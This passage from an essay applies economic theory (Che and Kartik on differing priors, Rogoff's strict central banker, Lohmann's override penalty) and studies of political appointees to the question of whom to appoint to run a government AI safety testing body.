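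All three arguments are mostly about goals, whereas a catastrophe estimate is a belief. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik studied an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but starts from a different prior. This adviser works harder to gather evidence than a like-minded one would, because he expects it to persuade the decision-maker. He is also more tempted to withhold evidence that would move the decision-maker the other way. Che and Kartik found that the decision-maker is still better off with at least some disagreement.

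That is probably the best theoretical argument for a president who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% to appoint a tester who puts it at 20%. It also gives him a reason for caution, because the tester might withhold reassuring results. Requiring her to report every test she runs would remove much of that danger while keeping the benefit of her extra effort.

### Rogoff's strict central banker

The best-known argument for appointing someone stricter than the government is in the economist Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Governments want low inflation and high employment. Suppose a government promises low inflation and workers agree their wages on that basis. Once wages are fixed, a little unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and firms hire more people, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Workers expect this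 and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with more inflation but no extra jobs.

Rogoff's solution was to give the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In a simplified form, society's loss is

*L* = (*n* − *k*)² + χπ²

Here *n* is employment compared with its normal level, *k* is how far above that level society wants employment to be, and π is inflation. The weight χ measures how much society dislikes inflation. Rogoff's banker minimises the same loss with a larger weight, χ + ε.

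Employment (*n*) in this model equals unexpected inflation plus a random shock, such as a jump in oil prices, that arrives after workers have agreed their wages. The banker's optimal choice of inflation (π) satisfies *n* − *k* + (χ + ε)π = 0. She cannot surprise workers on average, so *n* averages zero and inflation averages *k* ÷ (χ + ε). A stricter banker delivers lower inflation but does less to cushion shocks, because the share of each shock that reaches employment is (χ + ε) ÷ (1 + χ + ε), which rises with χ + ε.

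The table uses invented values of 1 for χ and *k* and 4 for the variance of the shocks. The last column uses society's own weight of 1 throughout.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches employment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67% | 3.47 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 75% | 3.61 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 91% | 4.35 |

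In this example, society does best with a central banker about twice as strict on inflation as it is. A banker ten times as strict does more harm than one who shares society's view. Rogoff proved that, in general, the best banker is stricter than society, but only to a finite degree.

### Whether releases create the same temptation

Rogoff's model is about inflation, so applying it to AI is only an analogy. A government might promise to block the release of any AI system that fails a safety test. Companies would then decide how much to spend on safeguards. By the time a system failed, its developer would have spent heavily on it and a Chinese rival might be close behind, so the government would be tempted to waive the rule. A company that expected a waiver would spend less on safeguards in the first place. An official known to be stricter than the government would make the promise more believable,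 and might rarely have to block a release.

The temptation looks similar, but Rogoff's remedy doesn't fit an official with a high estimate of the risk very well. His central banker agrees with everyone about how the economy works and only dislikes inflation more. The equivalent at a safety body is an official who shares the government's estimate but tolerates less risk, such as a version of Owen who would hold a model back at a 2% risk. An official with a mistaken estimate might be strict about the wrong models.

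The case for appointing a strict central banker depends on the banker being free from the government's control. The head of the US AI safety institute isn't, so appointing someone strict wouldn't make the government's promises more believable. People can also check a central banker's work against monthly inflation figures, but there are no comparable figures for a safety official.

Governments may also be tempted to be too harsh on AI companies. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough AI disaster, the public could be so furious that politicians would see interfering with AI companies as desirable in itself. Rogoff's reasoning would then favour an official who was calmer than the government and could be trusted not to punish companies that had kept their agreements.

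A very strict safety official could also do harm, as a very strict central banker can. Suppose hospitals urgently needed a new model to repair flaws in their software before criminals found them. The official might insist on the full tests anyway, just as the banker would hold down inflation after an oil shock even if workers lost their jobs. The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), in which the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. A minister could likewise have the power to waive a safety test if she published the waiver and her reasons. Voters would then know whom to blame, which also answers much of the case for choosing an official who agrees with the government.

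### Evidence on appointees

The theory leaves open how much harm disagreement does in practice. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu estimated this for the officers who manage American federal purchases. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Because the presidency changed parties during those years, they could compare the same officer's work under a president of the officer's own party and under one of the other party.

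Contracts ran further over budget when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. The difference was 8% of the average overrun, so if the average contract ran 10% over budget, a mismatched officer's would run 10.8% over. The evidence suggested that lower morale was the cause, since officers who disagreed with their leaders seemed to put less effort into the agency's mission.

Because the comparison is within each person, this is good evidence that political disagreement modestly harms performance. It applies only loosely to AI safety bodies, because purchasing officers do routine work under detailed rules, and their party is a poor guide to what they think about AI takeover. CBS found that views on AI don't follow partisanship closely. A tester who fears loss of control might lose heart under a president who dismisses the risk, or might work harder because she thinks nobody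 else will.

Choosing political allies also has drawbacks. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants. He used the grades from 0 to 100 that George W. Bush's budget office gave about 600 programmes for their purpose, planning, management and results. After he adjusted for differences between the programmes and agencies, the appointees' programmes scored roughly five or six points lower.

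Bush's own staff awarded the grades, so any favouritism would probably have helped his appointees. But Lewis couldn't assign managers at random, and presidents may send appointees to programmes that were already in trouble. His study also provides little evidence about a specialist like Christiano, who was neither a party loyalist nor a career official, and it didn't compare worried officials with relaxed ones.

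His results on managers' backgrounds may be more useful for choosing the head of a safety body. Managers who had previously run part of the same bureau, and those who stayed longer, got better grades. Neither more education nor experience running businesses or charities made a clear difference. Chris Fall shared the administration's priorities as far as anyone knows, but he had never worked at the institute and soon left.
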